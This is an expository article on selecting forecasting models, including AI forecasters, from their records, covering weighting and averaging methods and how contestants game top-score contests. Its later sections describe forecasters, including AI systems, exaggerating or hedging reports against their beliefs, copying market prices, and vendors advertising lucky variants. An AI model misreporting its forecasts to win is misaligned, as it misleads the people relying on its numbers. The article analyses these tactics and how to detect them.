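A system's record depends partly on the software built around the model, which can be kept when the model changes. In autumn 2025 the top five bots beat a plain bot using the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points a question, because they did better research and combined forecasts better. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that outside entries held second and third place on ForecastBench, one of them from xAI. In July xAI was still among the leaders. Cassi had refined its system since January but kept much the same design, so its earlier forecasts were still some evidence about the version that led in July.

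Weather centres run a new version of a model beside the old one for a while before they switch. A buyer of AI forecasts can do the same, and can compare the two versions' forecasts before any outcome is known. Suppose both versions answer a few hundred open questions, and their forecasts typically differ by five percentage points. If the old version's forecasts matched the true probabilities, the new version's expected Brier score would be only 0.05², or 0.0025, worse. The old record would still be a fair guide for questions of that kind. If the forecasts differ by 20 points, the gap could be 0.04, which is larger than B's lead over A in the valley, and the buyer should treat the new version as a new forecaster.

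### What has to stay the same

A good record best predicts accuracy on questions of the same kind. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market's current price, and a system can do well by staying close to it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus examined the 527 forecasters on the site in August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest. A high rank on these questions is therefore little help to the farmer, who has no market price for floods on one meadow.

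A forecasting model that does better on one measure can do worse on another. Metaculus used an automated search to find a better prompt for GPT-4.1, judging each prompt by how closely its forecasts matched those of the Metaculus human community. The chosen prompt beat the original by that standard, but in live forecasting on about 350 questions it did worse, averaging 2.8 points to the original's 4.7. Choosing a component by last season's results can also fail. In three seasons of tests, a different news-search service came out ahead each time, and none had a significant advantage.

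How far ahead the forecasts look also matters, though a good record can still predict accuracy when that horizon changes moderately. The Hindustan Times cites a finding by Mellers and her colleagues that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems over several years, because capable ones haven't existed long enough. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, believes that people are still better at forecasting that far ahead. It is also unclear how well an AI system's record on ordinary questions predicts its accuracy on conditional forecasts or on questions about AI progress.

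Finally, a model's success can use up the conditions that made it possible. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by using an AI forecaster to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said he couldn't multiply his money by as much again because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others were now running similar systems.

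## Turning scores into a choice of model

After a hundred weeks, model B has the best scores in the valley. Its lead over A may be luck, but the farmer still has to act next week. The farmer could follow whichever model has the best total so far (top-score selection), or average all the models and give more weight to those with better records. The weights could also shift quickly when the river changes, or the farmer could pick a different model for each kind of week.

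### Following the top scorer

Top-score selection is cheap and easy to explain, because the chooser pays for one model and can trace every decision to one forecast. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) compares this rule, called following the leader, with others by their regret, which is the chooser's total loss minus the total loss of the model that turns out to be best. (A loss is a score for which lower is better, such as the squared error.) If every weekly loss lies between 0 and 1, the regret of following the leader is at most the number of times the lead changes. When the weeks are independent and one model is better on average, the lead eventually stops changing and the regret stops growing.

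The rule of following the leader fails badly when the lead keeps changing. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two models. One loses ½ point in the first week and then alternates between losing 0 and 1, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. From the second week onwards, the model in the lead is always the one about to lose a point. Over a hundred weeks each model loses about 50 points, but a chooser who follows the leader loses 99. Real outcomes aren't arranged to defeat the rule, but epidemic models that take turns doing well as cases rise and fall could cause a milder version of this problem.

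### Weighting every model

Exponential weighting avoids this trap by never relying wholly on the leader. It works as follows.

1. Give every model the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Each week, average the models' forecasts using the weights, or pick one model at random with the weights as probabilities.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each model's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss that week and η is a number called the learning rate.
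4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

A learning rate near zero barely changes the weights, while a very high one puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring model, so the rule in effect selects that model.

Under the log score, a model's loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. At a learning rate of 1, the multiplier e^(−ℓ) equals that probability, so the procedure is Bayesian updating over models. Suppose three equally weighted models give a flood probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the flood happens. Multiplying each weight of ⅓ by these probabilities gives 0.267, 0.167 and 0.067, and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. If the models repeat their forecasts the next week and there is no flood, the multipliers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The weights become 0.281, 0.439 and 0.281, which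 puts the model with the 0.5 forecasts ahead.

The attraction of the method is a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the river. For K models, T weeks and losses between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from the starting weights. Before any dividing, the total weight after T weeks is the average of e^(−ηL) over the models, where L is a model's total loss. That average can't be smaller than the best model's own contribution to it, which is 1/K times its value of e^(−ηL). So −(1/η) times the logarithm of the total weight exceeds the best model's loss by at most (ln K)/η. The second term covers the gap between this quantity and what the chooser actually loses, which Hoeffding's inequality limits to η/8 a week. Setting η to √(8 ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and gives

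regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2)

For three models over a hundred weeks, the limit is 7.4 points, or 0.074 a week. That is more than three times B's lead over A, so the guarantee is not yet much use to the farmer. Halving the weekly limit would take four times as many weeks.

This limit also covers a chooser who picks one model at random each week. Averaging the forecasts does better under scores that penalise large errors disproportionately. With the log score and a learning rate of 1, the averaged forecast's total is at most ln K points behind that of the best of K models, however long the record. For three models, that is 1.1 points. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the limit for a learning rate η as (ln K)/η. For squared errors, this limit holds at learning rates up to ½. At a rate of ½, the farmer's averaged forecast would end at most 2.2 points behind the best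 model.

The learning rate matters a great deal in practice. The table shows the weights that the valley's models would have after their hundred weeks.

| Loss and learning rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, η = 1 | 0.006% | 99.994% | under 0.001% |
| Squared error, η = 0.5 | 23.1% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| Squared error, η = 0.3 | 29.4% | 57.8% | 12.8% |

Bayesian updating puts nearly all its weight on B because it assumes that one of the three models is right. A farmer who doubts that should prefer a lower learning rate. De Rooij and colleagues also describe AdaHedge, which automatically lowers the rate as it proves too high on the record so far. Their FlipFlop method alternates between AdaHedge and following the leader. They prove that FlipFlop's regret stays within a constant factor of the regret from following the leader or AdaHedge's regret bound, whichever is smaller.

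According to *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), exponential weighting is equivalent to a form of "follow the regularised leader". Frongillo and colleagues use this family of rules to limit what forecasters can gain by misreporting.

### When the best model changes

A long record can make the weights change too slowly. Suppose the town upstream paves its fields, and from then on the river floods in 90% of the dangerous weeks and 1% of the quiet ones. Model C's forecasts, which used to be exaggerated, are now exactly right. But C is 15.7 log points behind B and gains only about 0.115 a week on average, so it would take about 136 weeks to catch up under Bayesian updating.

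Fixed share is a remedy that Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed in the 1990s. It adds one step to exponential weighting. After each update, every model gives a fraction α of its weight to the other models in equal parts. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) writes the new weight of model i as

new weight of i = (1 − α) × (updated weight of i) + α/(K − 1) × (updated weights of all the others)

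With three models and α = 0.01, no model's weight can fall below half a per cent. C would then need to gain at most 5.3 log points on B, which would take about 46 weeks at the same average rate. The wait would be shorter than that because C also receives a little of B's weight every week.

If the best model never changes, giving away 1% of its weight every week lowers the averaged forecast's score by up to about 0.01 log points a week, or one point over the hundred weeks. Someone who expects the best model to change about once in T weeks can set α near 1/T. At α = 0 the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian averaging, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out.

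*Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that fixed share is mathematically the same as exponential weighting over every possible schedule of switches between models. Three models and a hundred weeks allow 3¹⁰⁰ schedules, but the sharing step makes it unnecessary to list them. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that, for a fixed number of switches and the log score, regret against the best schedule grows only with the logarithm of time.

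Someone who follows one model at a time may also have to pay for new software or staff training with each change. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) extends the analysis to this case. If a switch costs D, the regret over any stretch of up to τ weeks, including switching costs, is at most √(16Dτ ln(Kτ)). With K = 3 models, D = 1 and τ = 100 weeks, this limit is 95.5, while the most anyone could lose on forecasts is 100. The limit is reassuring only over thousands of decisions, so someone who makes one decision a week should change models rarely and for a specific reason, such as the paving.

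### Why simple averages are hard to beat

The simplest combination gives every model the same weight and never changes it. Under squared error, an exact identity explains why this works:

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts

If the flood comes, the earlier forecasts of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have squared errors of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.31. Their average forecast, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. The same rule holds for any set of forecasts, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller by more when the members disagree more. The average forecast can still do worse than the best member, as it does here.

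Economists have found for decades that weights fitted to the record often do no better than equal ones, though they ought to. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, gives the leading explanation, that fitting weights adds errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with showing that these errors can outweigh the benefit of fitting when the best weights are close to equal.

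Suppose two unbiased forecasters make unrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 1.2. Using only the better forecaster leaves an error variance of 1. A simple average of the two reduces it to 0.550, nearly as low as the 0.545 from the ideal weights of 54.5% and 45.5%. Estimating the weights from n past forecasts adds about 0.545/n to the error variance, so fitted weights beat equal ones only after about 120 forecasts.

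*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions two further causes. The relationships between forecasts and outcomes can break down, which makes weights based on earlier data misleading, and when all the candidates are weak, the ideal weights are nearly equal anyway. Weak tests may also explain part of the puzzle. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights on the same models must be surprisingly different before a standard test can distinguish their results, because errors in the underlying models obscure the difference.

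Averaging helps even when the forecasts are repeated answers from one AI system. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean, median and trimmed mean of ten forecasts performed similarly well across 1,610 questions, and all did much better than a single forecast.

Averaging helps less when the forecasters make the same mistakes. If the errors of the two forecasters above have a correlation of 0.8, the average's error variance is 0.99, hardly better than that of the better forecaster alone. At a correlation of 0.95 it is 1.07, which is worse than the better forecaster alone, so the chooser should drop the weaker one.

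In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five AI models. They tried all 101 divisions that took at most three forecasts from any model, on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best took two forecasts from a small model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because those two models' forecasts were so similar. Aitchison and colleagues work for the forecasting company Mantic. They give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best division on the same questions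 they used to score it, so the ranking of the models' contributions is more believable than the exact sizes.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that cheaper models can make up for lower accuracy by complementing each other. They combined pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench questions, using weights learned on separate data. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's strongest model. But each group had about 70 pairs, so some could have done well by luck, and a buyer would have to choose the right pair in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

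Choosing a single model sometimes works better than averaging several. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on new business ventures in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than every average, including an average of all 20 AI models and one of the top three. Combining it with the best human expert gave forecasts with a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's own. The comparison is biased toward the single model, because nobody knew which would be best until the results were in. Still, someone with strong evidence that one model is far ahead has little reason to average it with much weaker ones. Without such evidence, an equal average of a few good models that make different errors is the safer choice, and epidemic hubs have reached the same conclusion about their teams.

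### Choosing separately for each kind of question

The model that is best overall may not be best on every kind of question. Islam and Mohammed divided a marketplace's customers into four classes by how often the customers bought and how much the amounts varied. Three different methods did best across the four classes. DeepAR, the best method overall, did best only among customers with erratic or "lumpy" spending.

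Their firm chooses a forecasting method separately for each customer. It tests every method on earlier periods, discards those with too few tests or too much bias, and averages the forecasts of the best three. This did only slightly better than using one strong method for everyone, so most of the improvement came from dropping the firm's old baseline.

Splitting a record also leaves less evidence for each choice. Dividing it into four equal parts doubles the standard error of every comparison. The farmer has only twenty dangerous weeks to judge by, and splitting them evenly between two seasons would leave ten for each. A split makes sense when there is a reason to expect different models to win, as with forecasts of tomorrow's rain and next month's, and enough outcomes to check. Splitting wherever the scores happen to differ will mostly select models that were lucky.

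### The best model depends on the chooser

Two people can be right to choose different models, even with unlimited data and one kind of question. Suppose a second river floods on 20% of days, and two perfectly calibrated models forecast it. Model E gives a 5% chance of flooding on half the days and 35% on the other half. Model F gives 15% on 90% of days and 65% on the other 10%. Both have a Brier score of 0.1375.

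A flood without protection costs 1, and protection costs a smaller amount, θ. Protecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds θ. The table shows the average daily cost for people who follow each model.

| Cost of protection (θ) | Following E | Following F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 0.275 | 0.1625 | 0.1625 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

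When protection costs 0.1, F's forecasts are always high enough to justify it, so F's user pays 0.1 every day. E's user protects only on the 35% days, which costs 0.05 a day on average, and loses another 0.025 to floods on the other days. When protection costs 0.5, E's forecasts are never high enough to justify it, so E's user loses an average of 0.2 a day to floods. F's user protects on one day in ten, which costs 0.05 a day on average, and loses another 0.135 to floods on the other days. At very low or very high costs, neither model changes its user's decisions.

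A Murphy diagram extends this comparison to every possible cost of protection. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar charts for weather forecasts in 1977. The horizontal axis is θ, and each model's curve shows the average cost that its user could have avoided by knowing the outcomes in advance. A false alarm adds θ to this cost. A missed flood adds 1 − θ, since a user who knew the flood was coming would still have paid θ for protection. A lower curve is better, and E's is lower for θ between 0.05 and 0.275, while F's is lower between 0.275 and 0.65.

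The area under a model's curve is half its Brier score. E and F have equal Brier scores, so E's advantage on one side of the crossing exactly balances F's on the other. Other proper scores weight the values of θ differently. The log score gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and it ranks E ahead, at −0.423 a day against −0.445 for F. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing whose decisions to give the most weight.

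If one model's curve is never above another's, that model is at least as good for every chooser of this kind and under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. In the valley's record, B dominates both A and C, so neither farmer in the first example had a reason to prefer another model. For a finite record, it is enough to compare the curves at, and just below, the probabilities the models gave.

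Often neither forecaster in a pair dominates the other. In an artificial example with ten forecasters and 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found dominance in only three of the 45 pairs. Apparent dominance can also be due to chance. They compared how well a survey of professional forecasters and a statistical model predicted whether the US economy would shrink in the current quarter. Over 186 quarters, the survey's curve was lower at every θ, but the 95% confidence bands ruled out equal performance only at low values of θ.

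### Testing a leaderboard's winner in use

Besides protection costs, a leaderboard leaves out the cost of acting on forecasts that keep changing. A river authority that opens and closes its gate whenever the forecast changes will wear out the machinery, so it may do better with a slightly less accurate model whose forecasts are steadier. In *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, Kim (2026) offers a protocol for establishing when such costs make a leaderboard's winner the wrong choice. The tester fixes the models, the score, the rule for turning forecasts into actions and the value of the results, then compares the model with the best score to the model that gives the best results in use.

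The protocol requires reproducible data and a case in which the two winners differ once changing actions has a cost. The case must then pass four gates in order. Kim tried the protocol on 362 combinations of data, decision rule and switching cost, from fields such as bicycle hire, air quality and taxi demand. The two winners differed in 155 of them.

| Gate | What has to be true | Cases stopped |
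|---|---|---|
| Agreement at no cost | The best forecaster is also best in use when changing actions is free | 96 |
| Ties | The result doesn't depend on a near-tie between models | 2 |
| Uncertainty | The confidence interval for the loss from using the best forecaster lies above zero | 32 |
| Recurrence | The result recurs across enough repeats or parts of the data | 25 |

None of the 155 passed, but a separate test on hourly traffic data did. In that test, a method that reacts quickly to recent changes had the best forecasts, and it was also best for choosing 249 alerts when there was no penalty for changing them. When each change was penalized, a smoother method gave better results in all 100 repeats. The repeats all come from one dataset, so they are strong evidence about that setting but little evidence of how common the problem is.

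The protocol can show only that switching costs make a winner a bad choice. A winner may still be a bad choice if its case doesn't pass. The proven traffic case no longer passed when Kim cut it to 20 repeats or fewer, so some of the 25 cases stopped at the last gate may be real failures with too little data. In the 96 cases stopped at the first gate, the best forecaster was not the best in use even when changing actions was free, as can happen with E and F. Kim excludes these cases because switching costs can't be the cause, but someone choosing a model loses just as much whatever the cause is.

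Someone choosing a model for a single purpose can run a simpler check. They apply their own decision rule to each model's past forecasts, add up the losses those decisions would have caused, and test the week-by-week differences between models, as they would with scores.

### When everyone chooses the same model

If one model dominates its rivals, everyone choosing a model has a reason to use it. That choice may be right for each person and still be risky for the group. Suppose a hundred farmers in a valley each rely on a model that has a 20% chance of missing the next flood. If their models fail independently, about twenty farmers will lose their herds, and almost never more than 35. If they all use the same model, there is a 20% chance that all hundred will lose their herds. Each farmer faces the same risk either way, but an insurer or relief fund that could pay for 35 herds might not be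 able to pay for a hundred.

Using several brands of model provides less protection if the models tend to make the same errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made nearly interchangeable forecasts, which suggests that two farmers with different suppliers could easily make the same mistake. However, similar forecasts do not prove shared errors, since two good models should agree when the evidence is clear. It is better to check whether the models were wrong on the same questions.

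A model's dominance can also make it harder to judge. Modellers without customers may stop publishing forecasts, and then nobody can tell whether a bad season was hard for everyone or the leader has got worse. The leader can still be compared with the long-run flood frequency, but that is much easier to beat than a good rival. This argument is based on incentives rather than an observed pattern, and how quickly rivals would leave depends on their other funding.

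If the valley's users funded each model in proportion to its weight, the split would depend on the weighting rule. B would get 99.99% of the money under Bayesian updating and 71% under squared errors with a learning rate of ½. Fixed share guarantees every model a minimum, but half a per cent of the budget may not be enough to employ a team of hydrologists. The river authority could instead pay the teams behind one or two rival models a flat fee to keep forecasting the same questions, choosing them both for their scores and for making different mistakes from B's.

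## How forecasters game a contest for the best score

A strictly proper score encourages honesty if a forecaster's reward rises in step with their score. Under top-score selection, the forecaster with the highest total wins the contract or prize and the others get nothing, so the reward no longer rises in step with the score. Forecasters who want to win should then maximise their chance of finishing first, which often means reporting forecasts they don't believe.

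Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice forecasts 50%, which is exactly right, while Bob forecasts 90% and Charlie 10%. The table gives their quadratic scores, and the last row shows the score Alice would get by reporting 91% instead.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Chance of winning |
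|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bob, 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Charlie, 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Alice, 91% instead | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 50% |

Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win the contest, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. She would have an even chance of winning if she reported a probability above 90% or below 10%, although she would lose more than 0.16 points of expected score.

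Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, attribute this gaming to noise in outcomes. The outcome of a yes/no event is always 0 or 1, so it usually lies outside the range of sensible forecasts, and the most extreme forecast on that side is closest to it. A forecaster can therefore raise its chance of winning to nearly 50%, however many rivals it has, by reporting a probability just above or just below all the others.

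### Exaggerating to win

Extremising means reporting a probability closer to 0% or 100% than one believes. It can improve a forecaster's chance of beating a single rival. Witkowski and colleagues show this with two forecasters, the first of whom believes that an event has an 80% chance and the second a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% while the second still reports 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

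Real forecasters usually care about their scores as well as about winning, so Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters who are each paid for their own score and receive a bonus for beating the other. They find that a forecaster who wants to beat the other should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. Even a very small bonus can make this worthwhile. In the example above, reporting 91% instead of 80% lowers the first forecaster's expected score by 0.0121 but raises her chance of winning by 60 percentage points, so she gains from exaggerating if the bonus is worth more than about 0.02 points.

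She doesn't need to know her rival's forecast either. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, whether or not the event happens. If she believes the event has probability p and reports y, her chance of winning is

p × y + (1 − p) × (1 − y)

Her chance of winning is a straight line in y, as the expected absolute error was, so she does best by reporting 100% when p is above one half and 0% when it is below. When p is 80%, she wins 68% of the time if she reports it honestly and 80% of the time if she reports 100%.

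A forecaster who knows nothing gains even more from gaming the contest. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a contest between an informed forecaster, who knows whether an event has a 10% or a 90% chance, and an uninformed one, who can only say 50%. If both are honest in a one-question contest, the uninformed forecaster wins 10% of the time. If it instead tosses a coin to decide whether to report 0 or 100%, it wins half the time. The informed forecaster then does best by reporting 0 or 100% too, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

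Extremising appears in a record as overconfidence. Events forecast at 95% might happen only 80% of the time, and a few forecasts may be much bolder than the rest. After the 2015 round of a basketball prediction contest, Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341, advised entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting predictions for a few games by hand. He reported that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this. A scorer who finds similar bold guesses at both ends of a table has reason to suspect that luck separated the entrants.

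Exaggeration can occasionally help someone who combines forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one model of shared and private information, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely on the same public information, so their average gives too little weight to what each knows privately, and exaggeration partly corrects this. Better methods of combining forecasts can correct for it without exaggeration, and they work best with honest reports.

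### The 2017 March Mania winner

In March Machine Learning Mania, a contest on the data science competition site Kaggle, entrants predict the US college basketball tournament. They give a probability for every possible pairing of teams and may submit two sets of forecasts. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had aimed to finish in the top five, which carried a prize.

He built one model of the games and another, trained on the 2015 entries, of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival submissions 10,000 times and searched for the forecasts most likely to win a prize. According to the interview, quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that submitting his actual beliefs would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five place, compared with 25% for his optimised submission.

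The second figure covers two entries, so part of the gain may have come from having a second chance. Both figures are his own estimates, though he checked his model of the competitors. It predicted the fifth-place score well in 2016 and 2017, but in 2017 more entrants did well than it had predicted. His victory shows that a capable forecaster thought gaming worth the trouble, but we can't tell from a single win how much it helped. Witkowski and colleagues point out that gaming also hurts whoever runs the contest, because entrants spend time predicting each other when they could be improving their forecasts.

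The contest also let at most 67 of each forecaster's predictions be checked against a result, because a knockout tournament among 68 teams eliminates one team per game. Frongillo and colleagues describe it as having 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events, but 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among the teams.

Prizes other than cash can also create this incentive to gamble. The Good Judgment Project paid for its superforecasters to travel to a conference, and the title of superforecaster brought bragging rights. But anyone who won the title by gambling would probably have lost it the next year, so the superforecasters' steady accuracy suggests that few won it that way.

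### Whether more questions restore honesty

Monroe and colleagues show that honesty is not always the best strategy in a long contest, because a forecaster that is far ahead can protect its lead by hedging, which means moving its forecasts towards its rivals'. Many organisers assume that gaming fades as a contest gets longer, because luck averages out. Aldous, who simulated a tournament that the best forecasters lost, also wrote that honesty is best in the long run.

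In the counterexample, each of 32 events has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, chosen at random. One forecaster knows which, and the others know nothing and always forecast 50%, so each of them scores 24 points in total. The informed forecaster can report its true beliefs or hedge to 30% and 70%, halfway between its beliefs and its rivals' 50%. It loses only if the less likely outcome happens too often.

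| Informed forecaster's reports | Upsets it can survive | Chance of winning | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 10% or 90% | 9 of 32 | 99.92% | 29.1 |
| Hedged, 30% or 70% | 12 of 32 | 99.999% | 27.8 |

Hedging lowers a forecaster's expected score but makes the score steadier. It is the better way to win however many events the contest has, because an honest forecaster wins if fewer than 30% of the events are upsets, while a hedger wins if fewer than 40% are.

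But the gain from hedging is tiny. Over 32 events, hedging lowers the expected score by 1.28 points and reduces the chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to about 6 in a million. A forecaster who cared at all about its score would need a bonus for winning of about 1,600 points to make hedging worthwhile, compared with 0.02 points in the extremising example. Over 100 events, an honest forecaster would fail to win only about once in 40 million contests. The counterexample refutes the general claim, but organisers have little reason to worry that a runaway leader will hedge unless it cares only about winning.

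Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters do best by reporting probabilities close to their beliefs if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and about the outcomes, and neither is a clear favourite (each has very roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning). This is because a forecaster's chance of winning, plotted against their lead, forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. When the contest is close and has many questions, one question moves a forecaster only a short way along the straight part, so each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, and a proper score still rewards honest reports. The curve bends at the ends, so a forecaster who is far behind gains from taking risks, while one who is far ahead gains from avoiding them.

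As a contest adds questions, the limit on how far forecasts can depart from beliefs shrinks slowly. It varies roughly inversely with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes about 16 times as many questions. Adding questions also widens the gap between two forecasters of unequal skill, until one is far ahead and the conditions for the limit no longer hold.

Most contests have more than two good forecasters, and each has to beat the highest score among the others. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this again gives them a reason to extremise, as Landgraf did. They also conjecture that choosing the top scorer still picks one of the best forecasters if there are enough questions. If both conjectures are right, a contest may be a good way to hire a forecaster, but anyone who acts on the forecasts submitted during it will be relying on distorted numbers.

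Hedging appears in a record as underconfidence, such as when events given a 70% chance happen 90% of the time. This underconfidence is most suspicious when the leader's forecasts drift towards those of its nearest rival as the season goes on. Organisers can make hedging harder by sealing forecasts and publishing less about the standings during a contest, because forecasters can't protect a lead they don't know about.

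### Betting on one hidden cause

The results so far assume independent events. When many questions depend on one hidden cause, a longer contest can increase the benefit of gambling. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone secretly tosses a fair coin. Each question in the contest has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. Before the contest, the honest forecast for each question is 50%. The table gives the expected log score per question.

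| Forecast on every question | If the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score across the two cases, but in each case one of the gamblers is expected to score higher. When all three compete on 100 questions, the honest forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time, and less often with more questions.

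In a real contest, the hidden coin might be an election. A gambler can assume that the likelier candidate will win, or choose the candidate whose victory would make the other questions easier to predict. Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, as evidence that contestants can benefit from gambling even when outcomes are unrelated. One way is to bet against the other forecasters. The winner of a 2022 contest described doing this, and estimated the chance of winning as the probability that the predictions were right divided by the number of competitors who had made similar ones.

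A scorer can look for these bets by including the hidden cause as a question. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 55% chance but answers twenty related questions as though that candidate had won, its forecasts are inconsistent. Another sign is a record in which nearly all the good or bad scores trace back to one event. Separate test periods also make the bet less attractive, because the chance of guessing a fair coin flip correctly is one in two, but the chance of guessing four in a row is one in sixteen. The scorer can also ask for two forecasts on each related question, one for each election result, and score only the one that applies. In the coin example, everyone would then report two-thirds and one-third, leaving nothing to gamble on.

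### Extra entries

A vendor who can enter sixteen models can still game a test that runs over four periods. If each model predicts a different sequence of heads and tails, one is certain to get all four coins right, and the vendor can advertise that one. Alice would need only two entries to be sure of beating both Bob and Charlie, 91% under one name and 9% under another.

A vendor can get much the same result without planning any bets, by producing honest forecasts from many variants of a model and advertising the variant that happened to score best. In the data, one vendor's variants tend to give similar forecasts on most questions and very different ones on a few.

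Limiting the number of entries helps only if the organiser can tell who owns them. A simple safeguard is to make each vendor name one main entry before the first question and to ignore its other entries when choosing a model. Outside a contest, a vendor that won't show a buyer the records of its other versions may be hiding ones that did badly.

### Copying a crowd or a rival

A forecaster can also earn a good record by copying someone else's predictions. Markets and forecasting sites often publish probabilities for the same questions used in a test, and an AI system may find them in its training data or through its search tool. Paleka and colleagues cite the question of whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it on the Manifold site, and explaining their reasoning, since May 2023. A system that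 matches human forecasters on such a question may only have read what they wrote.

Copied forecasts can be accurate, so a chooser who only wants the market's price in a convenient form loses nothing by using them. Copying becomes a problem when the chooser has a question that no market covers, or averages the copier with its source and so counts one opinion twice. Copying a rival is also the surest way to hedge, because a second-placed forecaster can't overtake a leader that matches its forecasts on every remaining question.

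A forecaster who copies another tends to change their forecasts shortly after the source does, and in the same direction. The best evidence of copying is a shared mistake, such as a misread question that pushed both forecasts the wrong way, because accurate forecasters agree about clear cases anyway. Sealing forecasts prevents contestants from copying each other, but they can still copy a public market. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving every system the market's forecast and measuring how much each improves on it, so that a system that only copies the market scores zero.

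### Collusion

Bob and Charlie are each off by 40 percentage points, yet one of them always wins. If they collude by agreeing in advance to share the prize, they can profit every time without knowing anything about the event. A limit on entries per person doesn't prevent this, because each of them submits only one of the two entries that Alice submitted herself.

Two partners can use a second scheme when each forecaster is scored against the others' average score. On a question that few rivals answer, one partner submits an absurd forecast, which lowers the average and raises the score of everyone else who answered. The other partner also answers, and so gains on the rivals who skipped the question.

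Partners who bet on opposite sides submit forecasts that depart from the crowd's on the same questions in opposite directions. Honest forecasters who disagree about politics could produce the same pattern, so the pattern justifies asking who owns the entries but doesn't prove collusion. Dividing the reward in proportion to scores removes most of the profit from opposite bets, because their expected scores are poor. Checking identities and excluding questions with very few answers also help.

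### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

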